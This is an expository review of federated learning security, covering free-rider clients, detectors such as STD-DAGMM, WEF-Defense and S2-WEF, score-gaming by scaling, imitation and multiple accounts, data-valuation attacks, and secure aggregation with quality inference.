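*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, which compares features of each update with a baseline of previously accepted updates, so it doesn't need a long record of the client being rated. When the clients in a round are far from the baseline as a group, FedMAST stops using that distance to make decisions. This exception doesn't cover a single client with rare data. If the server rejects that client's first updates, the baseline will contain nothing like them when the client next takes part.

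## Clients that upload updates without training

A free rider wants the trained model, or a payment for helping to train it, without doing any training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first study of such clients. It gives two motives: the client has no usable data, or it wants to save computing time. Unlike an attacker, a free rider doesn't want to damage the model, because it hopes to use the model itself.

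When clients are organisations, one may also train honestly at first and stop later, for example because its budget shrinks or another participant becomes a competitor. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, notes that organisations usually rely on contracts, which do not show whether the agreed training takes place.

### What the server sees

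A client that doesn't train can make up an update only from random numbers and the global models it has received. The main types of free riding are:

- Unchanged model: the client returns the global model as it came, so its update is zero.
- Random values: the client fills its update with random numbers.
- Reused broadcast: the client uploads the last aggregate update, the difference between the last two global models, as its own.

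Some free riders add noise to the unchanged model. Their update is then pure noise, which the server can't distinguish from random values.

To compare the types, suppose that ten honest clients train and that their updates all have length 1. Any two of these updates have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whether they come from the same round or consecutive rounds. The agreement score is the one in Fed-PCA, computed here on values that follow a bell curve and are each rounded to "up" or "down".

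| Upload | Norm | Cosine with an honest update | Agreement with an honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Unchanged model | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Random values | any | about 0 | about 0 |
| Reused broadcast | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Checking an update's norm catches a client that returns the model unchanged, but not one that uploads random values. In a large model, random values are nearly at right angles to every honest update, but this identifies the free rider only if honest updates resemble one another. If clients have very different data, their honest updates may also be nearly at right angles to one another.

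A reused broadcast is the hardest upload to tell from honest work because it comes from other clients' real training. Averaging ten updates cancels much of their noise and keeps the direction they share, so the copy points closer to an honest client's next update than another honest update does. A server that rewards cosine similarity or agreement would therefore rate the free rider above the honest clients. The Fed-PCA experiments did not test this case. The copy has a lower norm than an honest update, but honest norms also vary with data and training settings, so a norm of 0.74 is not suspicious in itself.

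### Effect on the global model

Free riders slow training down but need not change where it ends. Suppose that clients returning the model unchanged have a share $f$ of the total weight, and let $\bar{x}_t$ be the average of the honest clients' parameters after training in round $t$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - f)\,\bar{x}_t + f\, x_t$$

If honest training on average leaves the model where it is, so that $\bar{x}_t = x_t$, then $x_{t+1} = x_t$ for any $f$ below 1, so training ends at the same point as it would without free riders. In the earlier example with one parameter, where every client takes five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each round leaves 59% of the distance to the optimum. With free riders, it leaves $f + 0.59(1 - f)$. Reducing the distance to 1% of its original value takes about 9 rounds without free riders, 20 if they have half the weight, and 110 if they have 90%.

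In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021, first posted in 2020) proved more generally that the expected difference between the models trained with and without free riders goes to zero. They assume that each client's loss is roughly quadratic near its optimum and that training noise is Gaussian. The result also holds for free riders that add noise to the unchanged model, although this added noise makes the final model vary more unless it fades over time.

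Their formula for the variance of this difference is less convincing. The variance it gives grows with the amount of data that free riders declare, even when they add no noise. But one of the formula's two terms describes the run without free riders, which cannot depend on what free riders declare. Calculating the variance of each run separately, under the same assumptions, shows instead that free riders who return the model unchanged make the global model less noisy, because they pull it back towards its previous position. In the one-parameter example, free riders with half the weight reduce the global model's variance by 56%. This fits the paper's experiments, where sudden peaks in the loss were smaller with free riders present.

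In those experiments, five honest clients trained with one, five or 45 free riders, each of which declared an average amount of data. The tasks were recognising digits, classifying photographs and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. On the Shakespeare text, even with 45 free riders, the final accuracy was within the range of 30 honest-only runs with different starting parameters. The loss fell only slightly more slowly with five free riders, but with 45 it did not reach its minimum in the available rounds. The global model's accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect free riders, even for a server that has test data.

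### The STD-DAGMM detector

Lin and colleagues tried to detect free riders by looking for unusual updates. They first used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. After training on all the clients' updates, it should rebuild typical updates well and unusual ones badly. But when a free rider uploaded very small random values, the autoencoder rebuilt that update better than any honest one, probably because numbers close to zero are easy to rebuild.

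They then tried an existing anomaly detector, the deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model (DAGMM). It compresses each update and reconstructs it, fits several bell curves to the compressed forms and reconstruction errors, and gives a high "energy" to updates that fit the curves badly. Their version, STD-DAGMM, also uses the standard deviation of the update's entries. When the average entry is close to zero, the standard deviation is almost exactly the update's norm divided by the square root of the number of parameters, so STD-DAGMM in effect adds the norm.

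The tests used MNIST, a two-layer network and 100 clients, one of them a free rider. DAGMM detected well-scaled random values even when most honest clients had images of only one digit. It missed a reused broadcast in round 5 when the server applied less than 30% of each aggregate update, which also made the copied update smaller. It also missed a reused broadcast with added noise. STD-DAGMM gave the free rider the highest energy in these cases.

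When 20 free riders sent the server's broadcasts back with added noise, no threshold completely separated them from the honest clients, and detection got worse as free riders made up a larger share of the clients. The tests with a single free rider used energies from two chosen rounds, with no threshold fixed in advance, so they don't show how often a working detector would wrongly flag honest clients.

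Free riders that uploaded the difference between the last two models they had received were easier to detect when clients took part in only some rounds. Those two models were then several rounds apart, so the difference covered several aggregate updates and was much larger than an honest update. Both detectors found all 20 free riders in this test.

Lin and colleagues left out clients that train on unrelated data, reasoning that a server could catch them with a validation set. A server without one would need another way to find them.

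### Tests with more free riders

*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) compared STD-DAGMM with simple statistics, using 100 clients, IID CIFAR-10 data and a network of 500,000 parameters. All the free riders added noise, either to an unchanged model or to a reused broadcast. For most detectors, the server flagged clients whose score was more than one standard deviation from the mean. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that are free riders with the share of free riders that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The last row is a calculated baseline.

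| Detector | Unchanged, 10 free riders | Reused, 10 free riders | Unchanged, 40 free riders | Reused, 40 free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Cosine | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| STD-DAGMM | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Stability of inferred class mix | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Signs of training on the server's examples | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Flagging every client | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

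The norm was worse at detecting reused broadcasts than noise. With 40 free riders reusing broadcasts, it did no better than flagging every client would. The cosine did badly throughout, but this version compared each client with only one randomly chosen client, so chance affected it more than it would affect an average over many clients. STD-DAGMM found almost none of the 40 free riders, perhaps because such a large group no longer looked unusual.

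The flagging rule also produces many false positives. If every client is honest and scores follow a normal distribution, about a third of the scores fall more than one standard deviation from the mean. A server that used this rule to withhold payment would punish many honest clients.

Recasens and colleagues proposed the fourth and fifth detectors in the table, both of which adapt privacy attacks to detect free riders. One infers each client's class mix from its last-layer update. The inferred mix should vary from round to round by about the same amount for all honest clients, and usually by less or more for a free rider. The server can use noise images instead of real data, but the method relies on the number of examples each client reports. With eight clients, one free rider and strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, its F1 score was 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the norm-based detector.

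The detector with the best results requires every client to train on 100 labelled examples from the server as well as on its own data. The server then checks whether the client's update is more similar to the gradients of those examples than to the gradients of other examples. Because each client is checked separately, a large number of free riders doesn't weaken the detector. However, it needs labelled data, and a client that trained only on the server's examples passed the check.

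### How often each parameter changes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, use information about the course of local training, not only its result. Their method, WEF-Defense, records the weight evolving frequency of each parameter in the second-to-last layer. After each local training pass, the client compares every parameter's change $\delta_{i,j}$ with the average change in that layer, which has $m$ parameters, and adds 1 to the parameter's count if

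$$|\delta_{i,j}| > \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} |\delta_{i,k}|$$

Suppose four parameters change by 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in one pass. Only the first change exceeds the average of 0.02, so only that parameter's count goes up. After three passes, the counts might be 3, 1, 0 and 2. A free rider that makes up only its final parameters has no separate passes to count, so in the tests it calculates its counts from the total change, and each count is either zero or the maximum.

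Each client uploads these counts with its parameters, and the server adds up each client's counts over rounds. For each client, the server computes the distance and cosine similarity between its counts and other clients' counts, as well as the mean of its counts. It measures how far each of these three values deviates from the average client's, combines the deviations, and flags every client whose total is within 0.05 of the highest.

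The server cannot check the counts. It knows the parameters at the start and end of local training, but the counts depend on the steps between, which only the client sees. A client could report counts that have nothing to do with its upload. WEF-Defense is therefore not strictly a data-free score, because it relies on a report from the client being rated. Chen and colleagues argue that free riders cannot imitate honest counts because they do not train. They also tested free riders that simulate several training passes with noise. These still failed to get a good model, but the results do not rule out better imitations.

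In the WEF-Defense experiments with ten clients, the server gave flagged clients a separate model built only from flagged clients' uploads. The experiments measured success by the accuracy of the best model a free rider obtained. With IID MNIST data and one free rider reusing broadcasts, this accuracy was 98% under federated averaging, 88% under RFFL (the cosine-based reputation method), and 10% under WEF-Defense, the same as guessing. WEF-Defense identified free riders of this type by round 3 on all five datasets, while RFFL never identified them. RFFL's failure is expected from the earlier example with ten clients, since a reused broadcast agrees well with the honest updates.

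WEF-Defense did slightly worse than RFFL on non-IID traffic-sign images with one free rider reusing broadcasts, where the free rider obtained 30% accuracy under WEF-Defense and 28% under RFFL. The server also flags at least one client in every round, even if all are honest, because it flags every client whose deviation is within 0.05 of the highest, and that always includes the client with the highest deviation.

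The same rule makes the results with nine free riders and one honest client hard to interpret. The honest client would probably have the most unusual counts, so the server would flag it instead of the free riders. This would still separate the two groups and keep the free riders from getting a good model, which would count as a success in the experiment. But a server that used the flags to decide payment would pay the wrong clients.

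### Clients that stop training later

Adding up counts over rounds makes it harder to detect a client that trains honestly at first and then stops, because its early counts can hide its later behavior. Nakamura tested WEF-Defense with ten clients, three of which stopped training after two rounds. When these three reused the server's broadcasts on IID MNIST data, the F1 score for detecting them was 0.20. Using only the current round's counts did not improve that score, although it often improved detection of clients that faked their updates in other ways.

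In each round of Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, the server uses its own broadcasts to compute the counts that a client reusing the last two global models would report, and measures how closely each client's counts match them. To catch random values, it also measures how much clients deviate from one another, as WEF-Defense does. If these two scores split the clients into two clearly separate groups, the server flags the more unusual group, provided that at least half its members exceed the threshold on one of the scores.

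The main tests had ten clients, one of which stopped training after two rounds. They covered four datasets, IID and non-IID data, and five kinds of free riding. S2-WEF had an average F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations. Against reused broadcasts on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the scores were:

| Detector | F1 score |
|---|---|
| STD-DAGMM | 0.58 |
| WEF-Defense, current round only | 0.00 |
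| S2-WEF | 0.98 |

STD-DAGMM may have done worse than usual because Nakamura trained it on honest updates from a different division of the data. S2-WEF's lowest score was 0.86, on non-IID census data. In one of the five runs on that data, an honest client's counts happened to resemble those of a reused broadcast, and the server flagged that client.

S2-WEF raised more false alarms when there were no free riders, flagging honest clients 8.8% of the time on the census data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. With ten clients, that is almost one false alarm per round. On CIFAR-10 with one free rider, the rate was below 1%. The difference is probably because S2-WEF still uses the rule that sets the deviation threshold just below the highest score, so one client exceeds it even when all are honest. The false alarms hardly affected the model, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.2 points, but they would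 matter if the server fined or expelled clients after a single flag.

Other recent detectors can handle clients that change their behaviour, but they need more information. According to Nakamura, FRAD (2024) uses details such as clients' data quality and computing resources, and ZeTFRi (2025) needs a dataset at the server. Both also need examples of honest behaviour to train on in advance.

S2-WEF needs neither a dataset nor such examples, but it still relies on self-reported counts from clients. A client that has trained honestly for some rounds knows what honest counts look like, and Nakamura does not resolve how to detect a client that learns to imitate those counts. One suggestion is for the server to randomly choose which layer the counts must cover, so a free rider would have to imitate many layers.

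## Raising a score without better data

A free rider that reuses a broadcast can outscore honest clients because the server rates the uploaded numbers, not the data behind them. Clients with data can exploit this too, sometimes just by multiplying the numbers they upload.

### Scaling an update

If a client multiplies its update by a positive number $c$, it also multiplies the update's norm by $c$. A client whose update has a norm of 0.6 can raise it to 1.8 by tripling every entry, and a server that gives higher scores to updates with larger norms, as in Newt, will rank that client higher.

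Although cosine similarity ignores length, a client can raise its score by scaling up its update if it is compared with an aggregate that includes that update. Xu and Lyu, for example, compare each client with a weighted sum of all updates. Suppose two equally weighted clients upload (1, 0) and (0, 1). The aggregate is (0.5, 0.5), and both clients have a cosine of 0.71 with it. If the first client triples its update, the aggregate becomes (1.5, 0.5). The first client's cosine rises to 0.95 and the second's falls to 0.32.

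The cheat needs a larger scaling factor when there are more clients. Suppose nine honest clients all upload the same update of length 1, and a tenth uploads a vector of random numbers with length $c$. In a large model, this random vector is nearly at right angles to the honest updates.

| Length of the random update | Its cosine with the aggregate | Cosine of each honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
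| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 27 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

If the honest updates agree less, a smaller factor is enough. When any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, the random update matches their score at a length of 5. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *ACE* that, for weighted averages, scaling up an update never lowers its cosine with the aggregate, and a large enough factor makes that cosine at least as high as any other client's.

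CGSV prevents this by giving all updates the same length before averaging them. In the first example, both clients then stay at 0.71 however much the first one scales its update. RFFL should be equally safe, since Xu and Lyu also equalise lengths, but the version in the ACE experiments apparently left this step out. When one client doubled its updates in those experiments, the global model's accuracy changed by at most 0.07 points under CGSV and by up to 1.5 points under RFFL. Scaling also has no effect on CoAst or SpectralFed, because their scores don't depend on an update's length.

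Another remedy is to leave the client's own update out of the reference, as FedCE does. The client then cannot raise its own cosine by scaling its update, but scaling can still distort the reference for other clients. If A uploads (1, 0) and B and C both upload (0, 1), B's cosine with the average of the other two is 0.71. If A triples its update, B's cosine falls to 0.32.

Making all updates the same length does not help if the server then weights them by the number of examples each client reports. In the two-client example, if the first client claims three times as many examples as the second, the scores are 0.95 and 0.32, the same as if that client had tripled its update.

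### Misreported norms

In optimal client sampling, a client can lie about its norm. In the earlier example with weighted norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two expected uploads, the client with norm 4 uploads with probability 0.8. If it reports 12 instead, the formula gives it a probability of 1.33, which the server cuts to 1. The other three share the remaining expected upload, so their probabilities fall from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5.

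This lie does little damage to the model. It raises the variance of the server's result from 20 to 22, still well below the 30 of uniform sampling. The damage would be greater if the client with norm 1 reported 12. That client would upload in every round instead of every fifth, and the variance would rise to 52 because the clients with large updates would upload too rarely.

A false report alone doesn't give a client more weight in the long run, but it can earn the client more rewards if the server rewards each upload. A server that sees individual uploads can check them against the reports. For example, a client that reports 12 and is selected with probability 1 should send a weighted update of length 12. A client that tripled its report can pass this check by actually tripling its update, but this also triples its weight in the aggregate.

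In the algorithm that Chen, Horváth and Richtárik published, the clients make the random draws themselves, so a client can also gain weight by ignoring its draw. The client with norm 1 should upload in one round out of five, with its update multiplied by 5. If it uploads every round, it gets five times its proper weight without misreporting its norm. The server could prevent this by making the draw itself.

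### Imitating the aggregate

An update scaled to nine times the length of the others is easy to spot. A less conspicuous way to get a high score is to upload an update close to the aggregate. Xu, Jia and colleagues showed that a client with poor data can do this by predicting the aggregate from earlier global models, which every client receives anyway. Their attack, ACE, doesn't require the other clients' updates, the server's validation data or the scores the server computes.

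The tests of the attack used ten clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The clients had equal shares of the data, different amounts of data, or data from different numbers of classes. The server used one of five rating methods. CGSV and RFFL need no test data. The other three use validation data. One computes Shapley values, another computes leave-one-out effects, and CFFL measures the accuracy of each client's own model. The attacker was the client that scored lowest when it trained honestly.

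The table shows the attacker's share of all scores on CIFAR-10, first when it is honest and then when it uses ACE, and its final rank among the ten clients. An equal share would be 0.1, and shares can be negative when a method gives some clients negative scores.

| Rating method | Equal data | Different amounts | Different numbers of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFFL | 0.096 → 0.192, 1st | 0.045 → 0.196, 1st | 0.096 → 0.189, 1st |
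| CFFL | 0.099 → 0.105, 1st | 0.086 → 0.106, 2nd | 0.079 → 0.115, 2nd |
| Shapley values | 0.092 → 0.151, 1st | −0.024 → 0.137, 2nd | −0.392 → 0.119, 5th |
| Leave-one-out | 0.051 → 0.231, 1st | −0.136 → 0.174, 2nd | – |

The last cell is empty because the paper repeats the Shapley figures there, probably by mistake. If a server split $100,000 among clients according to their RFFL scores, the client with the least data would receive $19,600 instead of $4,500.

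The attack also worked with more clients. With 10, 20 or 50 clients under CFFL and RFFL, the attacker came first in 14 of 18 settings and never finished below fourth. It also succeeded when the attacker guessed the server's rating method wrong. When the server selected only half the clients in each round, the gains were mostly smaller.

ACE also worked against CGSV, which gives all updates the same length, so doing this does not stop imitation. Scaling up an update that already points towards the aggregate adds little. Under RFFL with equal data, multiplying the imitating update by 2.5 raised the attacker's share only from 0.192 to 0.207.

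Other shortcuts worked less reliably than ACE. When clients held different numbers of Tiny-ImageNet classes and CFFL rated them, ACE lifted the attacker from last place to second. The attacker stayed last when it reused the last broadcast with added noise, doubled its honest update, or padded its dataset with altered copies of its own images. Padding did slightly better than ACE in a few cases with IID data. Honest training took between 7 and 271 times as much computation as ACE.

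Imitation hardly harms the global model, and often helps it. Across all datasets, splits and rating methods, final accuracy was between 1.40 points lower and 3.75 points higher than when the same client trained honestly. The paper reports a maximum loss of 1%, slightly less than its table shows. The biggest gains came when clients had different numbers of classes, because the imitation replaced an update from poor data with one based on the other clients' better data. Monitoring only the model's accuracy would therefore not reveal the imitation.

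### Why validation data don't solve the problem

The three methods with validation data failed for a similar reason. An imitation of the aggregate is a fairly good update, so it passes a quality test. The test measures the upload but doesn't show where it came from, so missing test data is only part of the problem.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, attacked Shapley and leave-one-out scores more directly. Their attacker adjusted its update to maximize its own score. With five clients and IID census data, this roughly tripled the attacker's leave-one-out score in the third round and doubled its approximate Shapley value. But the attacker needed the server's entire validation set and had to see the other clients' updates before the server combined them.

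This attack also tended to improve the global model. Pejo and colleagues therefore ask whether it should count as malicious, since the client delivered a better update by the agreed measure. If the server is paying for improvements to the model, the client has earned its money. But if the payments are meant to attract clients with good data, the server is paying for something it didn't get, and the clients that did have good data receive smaller shares.

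A second attack lowers a chosen rival's score. It needed only 1–3% of the validation set, but in every case the attacker's own score fell more than the victim's. It worked best with non-IID data, where an attacker can more easily harm one client without harming the rest, so clients with unusual data are the easiest targets. When the attacker repeated it over several rounds, the global model's loss rose enough for simple monitoring to reveal the attack, though such monitoring requires test data.

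### Countermeasures against ACE

Xu, Jia and colleagues count six countermeasures, one of which is random guessing. Four of the others look for outliers:

- Multi-Krum flags the clients whose updates are farthest from the others.
- Trimmed-Mean flags the clients that most often have the highest or lowest values for individual parameters.
- FABA flags the update farthest from the average.
- Sniper finds the largest group of updates that are all close to one another and flags the rest.

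The fifth defence is FoolsGold. The tests used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them malicious, and the server was given the number of attackers. Random guessing would catch the attacker in 10% of rounds, but none of the five defences caught it in more than 3.3%. Most caught it in 1.7% (one round out of 60), and FoolsGold never did.

The outlier tests did worse than guessing because they flag the updates farthest from the middle, and an imitation of the aggregate lies near the middle. The farthest update almost always belongs to an honest client. FoolsGold was unlikely to catch the attacker in this test because it looks for several accounts that act alike, and the attacker had only one.

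Zhang and colleagues designed FRECA to withstand malicious clients, but it could reward imitation. If nine honest clients are at distance 1 from its reference update and an imitator is at distance 0.5, the imitator gets 18% of the weight and each honest client gets 9%. The ACE experiments did not include FRECA, so they did not test this.

### Honest clients that filters remove

Stricter filters would not fix this. A client with rare data is often farther from the others than an imitator, so any distance limit that excludes the imitator would exclude that client first. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that trimming may remove good models trained on underrepresented data. They also criticise the original Krum rule, which uses one client's update as the new aggregate and ignores the rest. In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, Krum would choose A or B in every round because their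 updates are identical, so the global model would never learn C's digits.

A strict filter can also distort the scores of the clients that remain. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients random labels for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their images, respectively, and rated the clients with a cosine-based score. The table gives each client's share of the total score.

| Randomised labels | Averaging | Krum |
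|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.188 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| 50% | 0.206 | 0.192 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.212 |

Clients with cleaner labels earned higher scores under ordinary averaging, but the client with correct labels came last under Krum. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum chose a bad update because nearly every client had some wrong labels, so the scores measured cosine similarity to that bad update.

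### Several accounts under one owner

In a Sybil attack, one participant joins under several identities. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) explains that federated learning is vulnerable to this when clients can join and leave freely, and cites an experiment in which two such identities were enough to make a model read the digit 1 as 7. The attack is easier when clients are phones than when they are hospitals or banks under contract, though a company could still enrol two subsidiaries.

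Opening extra accounts raises a client's cosine score just as scaling its update does, even when all updates have the same length. Suppose the client with the update (1, 0) opens three accounts and uploads the same update from each. The aggregate is (0.75, 0.25), so each of its accounts scores 0.95 and the other client scores 0.32, the same scores as if it had tripled one update. But the client now collects three scores, so its share of the total is 90%, compared with 75% for tripling and 50% for honest behaviour.

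Clients can also raise scores that compare them with their peers. In the Fed-PCA example with two possible values, two honest clients score 0.3 with each other. Two accounts that upload the same random numbers agree on every parameter, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the server compares every client with all the others, seven such accounts get a higher average than ten honest clients, even though they are a minority and use no data. The truthfulness theorem does not cover this case because it assumes honest peers.

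A client can raise its Shapley value without better data even if the server has a perfect test set. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that when extra data bring diminishing returns, a data owner can gain by copying its data to a second identity. If A in the earlier example opens a second account with the same pictures, three accounts equally split the 0.70 that A and B used to share. A's total rises from 0.35 to 0.47, and B's falls to 0.23. With ten accounts, A would get 0.64.

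The Banzhaf value, which Han and colleagues compare with the Shapley value, gives equal weight to every group a client could join. With it, A's total stays at 0.35 when A opens the second account, but B's value falls from 0.35 to 0.175. If the server divides a fixed budget in proportion to the values, A's share therefore rises from 35% to 42%. Leave-one-out gives all copies zero, which removes the incentive to open a second account but also leaves the honest client B with nothing.

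Another approach is to penalise similar datasets. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a version of the Shapley value that does this, but its payments need not add up to the total value created. The penalty also falls on honest clients like B whose data resemble someone else's. The survey describes another scheme in which the extra reward from copying does not cover the cost of taking part. A fixed cost per account deters copying without a test for similarity, but it may also keep small honest clients away.

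A client can also use one account to earn repeatedly from the same work. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes replay attacks, in which a client resubmits a valuable update in later rounds, and argues that detecting them requires storing all past updates. Storing only a short hash of each update would catch exact copies, but not copies with a little added noise.

### Defences that change the score

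Two newer methods try to remove the benefit of cheating by changing how the score works, but both need test data. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) study servers that retrain models on parts of the clients' data to measure what each part is worth. A client with several blocks of data also takes part in the runs that leave out one of its blocks, and it can sabotage them. Suppose the model's accuracy is 0.90 with a block and would be 0.89 without it, so the block is worth 0.01. If the client uses corrupted data in the run without the block and the accuracy drops to 0.40, the block appears to be worth 0.50.

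In a test with three clients and data on rented flats, such misreporting raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139%. Its leave-one-out value, which started near zero, rose more than 500-fold. The proposed remedy, Truth-Shapley, computes a client's total only from runs in which each client uses either all of its data or none. Every run that includes the client counts in its favour, so sabotage would lower its own score.

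The attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley in any test. This follows from the experiment's design, because the attacker misreports only in runs where it would gain, and there are no such runs under Truth-Shapley. Truth-Shapley's guarantee also assumes that each client believes its real data produce the best model. A client with poor data has reason to doubt this if it can imitate the aggregate.

The second method is the Everybody-Else score of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues (2026). Each client uses a shared test set to measure how much the other clients' updates add to its own, and how well they perform without it. The server computes a client's score only from the other clients' reports. One drawback is that useless clients still get credit. In an example from the paper, client A adds nothing to any group, B adds 1 and C adds 2. Their Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2, but their Everybody-Else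 scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

A client can lower the others' scores by reporting values that are too small. In one experiment with six clients, each client determined between 13% and 31% of every other client's score. The method then rescales all scores to a fixed total, so underreporting also raises the client's own score. If B reports zeros in the example, the scores before rescaling are 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 0.75 for C. These add up to 2 instead of 3, so rescaling raises B's score from 1 to 1.5. Clients can therefore gain indirectly, despite the guarantee that they cannot directly manipulate their own scores. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of the reports with a median, which would limit the effect of one false report.

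The method also works only if clients train honestly, do not collude and have only one account each. It therefore protects the reporting step but does not protect against a client that imitates the aggregate during training.

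## Secure aggregation, clipping and added noise

Most of the scores described so far require the server to see each client's update. Many federated systems prevent this, because an update can reveal details of the client's data. Secure aggregation hides individual updates. Clipping and added noise leave them visible but change their length and direction, which most data-free scores measure.

### How the masks cancel

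In secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask. One of the two adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey of such protocols, gives the upload of client $i$ as

$$y_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j > i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} m_{ji}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like a clock, so a masked value looks like any other random value.

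Suppose three clients have the one-parameter updates 3, 5 and 9, and numbers wrap around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 75, and clients 2 and 3 share 62. The uploads are then 18, 27 and 72. They add up to 117, which wraps around to 17, the correct sum.

If client 3 loses its connection before uploading, its masks no longer cancel, and the other two uploads add up to 45 instead of 8. In the protocol of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), the clients give one another shares of their secrets in advance so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. A server could falsely report that a client had dropped out and use the shares to unmask its update, so each client also adds a private mask. The others help remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

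With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates each round. If three clients' updates add up to (3, 0), each may have uploaded (1, 0), or one may have uploaded (3, 0) while two free riders uploaded zeros. The server therefore can't compute individual norms, cosines, agreement scores or entropies, and it can't rescale updates to the same length before adding them. Optimal client sampling still works approximately because it needs only sums of norms.

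Clients could report their own norms or losses, but the server couldn't check these values against the hidden updates. *Active Federated Learning* (2019), which selects clients by a value they report, warns that even one number per client may reveal too much, and that adding noise to protect it may lead the server to select worse clients.

### Sums over changing groups

If different clients take part in each round, the sums can still reveal information about individual clients. Suppose clients A, B and C upload the same numbers every time, and the server sees A + B = 5, B + C = 10 and A + C = 9. These sums add up to 24, which counts each client twice, so A + B + C = 12 and C = 7. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that the usual privacy guarantee covers only a single round, so it doesn't rule out comparing sums across rounds.

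Real updates change from round to round, which makes them harder to separate. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) recovered individual updates in simulations, some with thousands of clients. The method assumes that the server can keep the global model fixed across rounds and knows roughly how often each client has taken part. Using it to rate clients would remove the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide.

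Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, try to infer only how clients rank by data quality. Their server knows who took part in each round and measures how much the global model's accuracy improved on a test set. It then applies two rules:

- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its clients gain a point and the previous round's clients lose one.
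- If a round makes the model worse, its clients lose a point.

The first of these combines two of the paper's rules, which always apply together. Suppose A and B train in round 1, B and C in round 2, A and D in round 3, and C and D in round 4, and accuracy changes by 4, 1, 3 and −1 percentage points. Accuracy rises more in round 3 than in round 2, so A and D each gain a point and B and C each lose one. Accuracy falls in round 4, so C and D each lose a point. The totals are 1 for A, −1 for B, −2 for C and 0 for D. Each score depends partly on who else was in the round, but with random selection this evens out over time.

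The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two networks for each dataset. There were 5, 25 or 100 clients, of which 2, 5 or 10 respectively trained in each of 100 rounds. The share of random labels fell evenly from 100% for the first client to zero for the last. The inferred order correlated positively with the true order in all twelve settings, but less strongly when there were more clients. Leave-one-out scores, which need individual updates, matched the true order better, especially with many clients.

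The method detected saboteurs better than free riders. When one client in five reversed its updates, it finished 23 to 27 points below the average for honest clients. A single free rider among 100 clients, uploading zeros, finished below the honest clients' average in only two of the four combinations of dataset and network. With ten clients selected per round, each client takes part in only about ten of the 100 rounds, and a missing update changes the average of ten updates very little.

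Quality Inference therefore works without individual updates, but it needs test data at the server. All of these tests used IID data. The method cannot work if every client takes part in every round, as is usual when the clients are organisations, because the group of clients never changes. Pejó and colleagues recommend full participation as a way to stop the leak.

### Overlapping groups of organisations

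The server can create different groups even when every client takes part. In *FedGT* (2023), it arranges clients into overlapping groups and receives a separate sum from each. The group size determines how much privacy clients give up so that the server can find bad ones. Groups of one would reveal every update, while a single group of all clients is ordinary secure aggregation.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, combined these groups with the rules of Quality Inference, comparing groups within a round and between neighbouring rounds. They trained 15 clients for 20 rounds, gave them increasing shares of random labels, and correlated each method's ranking with the ranking by label errors:

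| Data | Quality Inference with groups | FedGT over many rounds | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Skin photographs, non-IID | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The lower figures for leave-one-out on non-IID data don't necessarily mean that it rated clients less accurately. The reference ranking is based only on label errors, but a client with some wrong labels may also be the only one with examples of a class. In a separate test on non-IID CIFAR-10, five of the 15 clients had systematically wrong labels. The combined method detected them with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for cosine similarity to the global model, a method that needs access to individual models. On IID data, both methods were nearly perfect.

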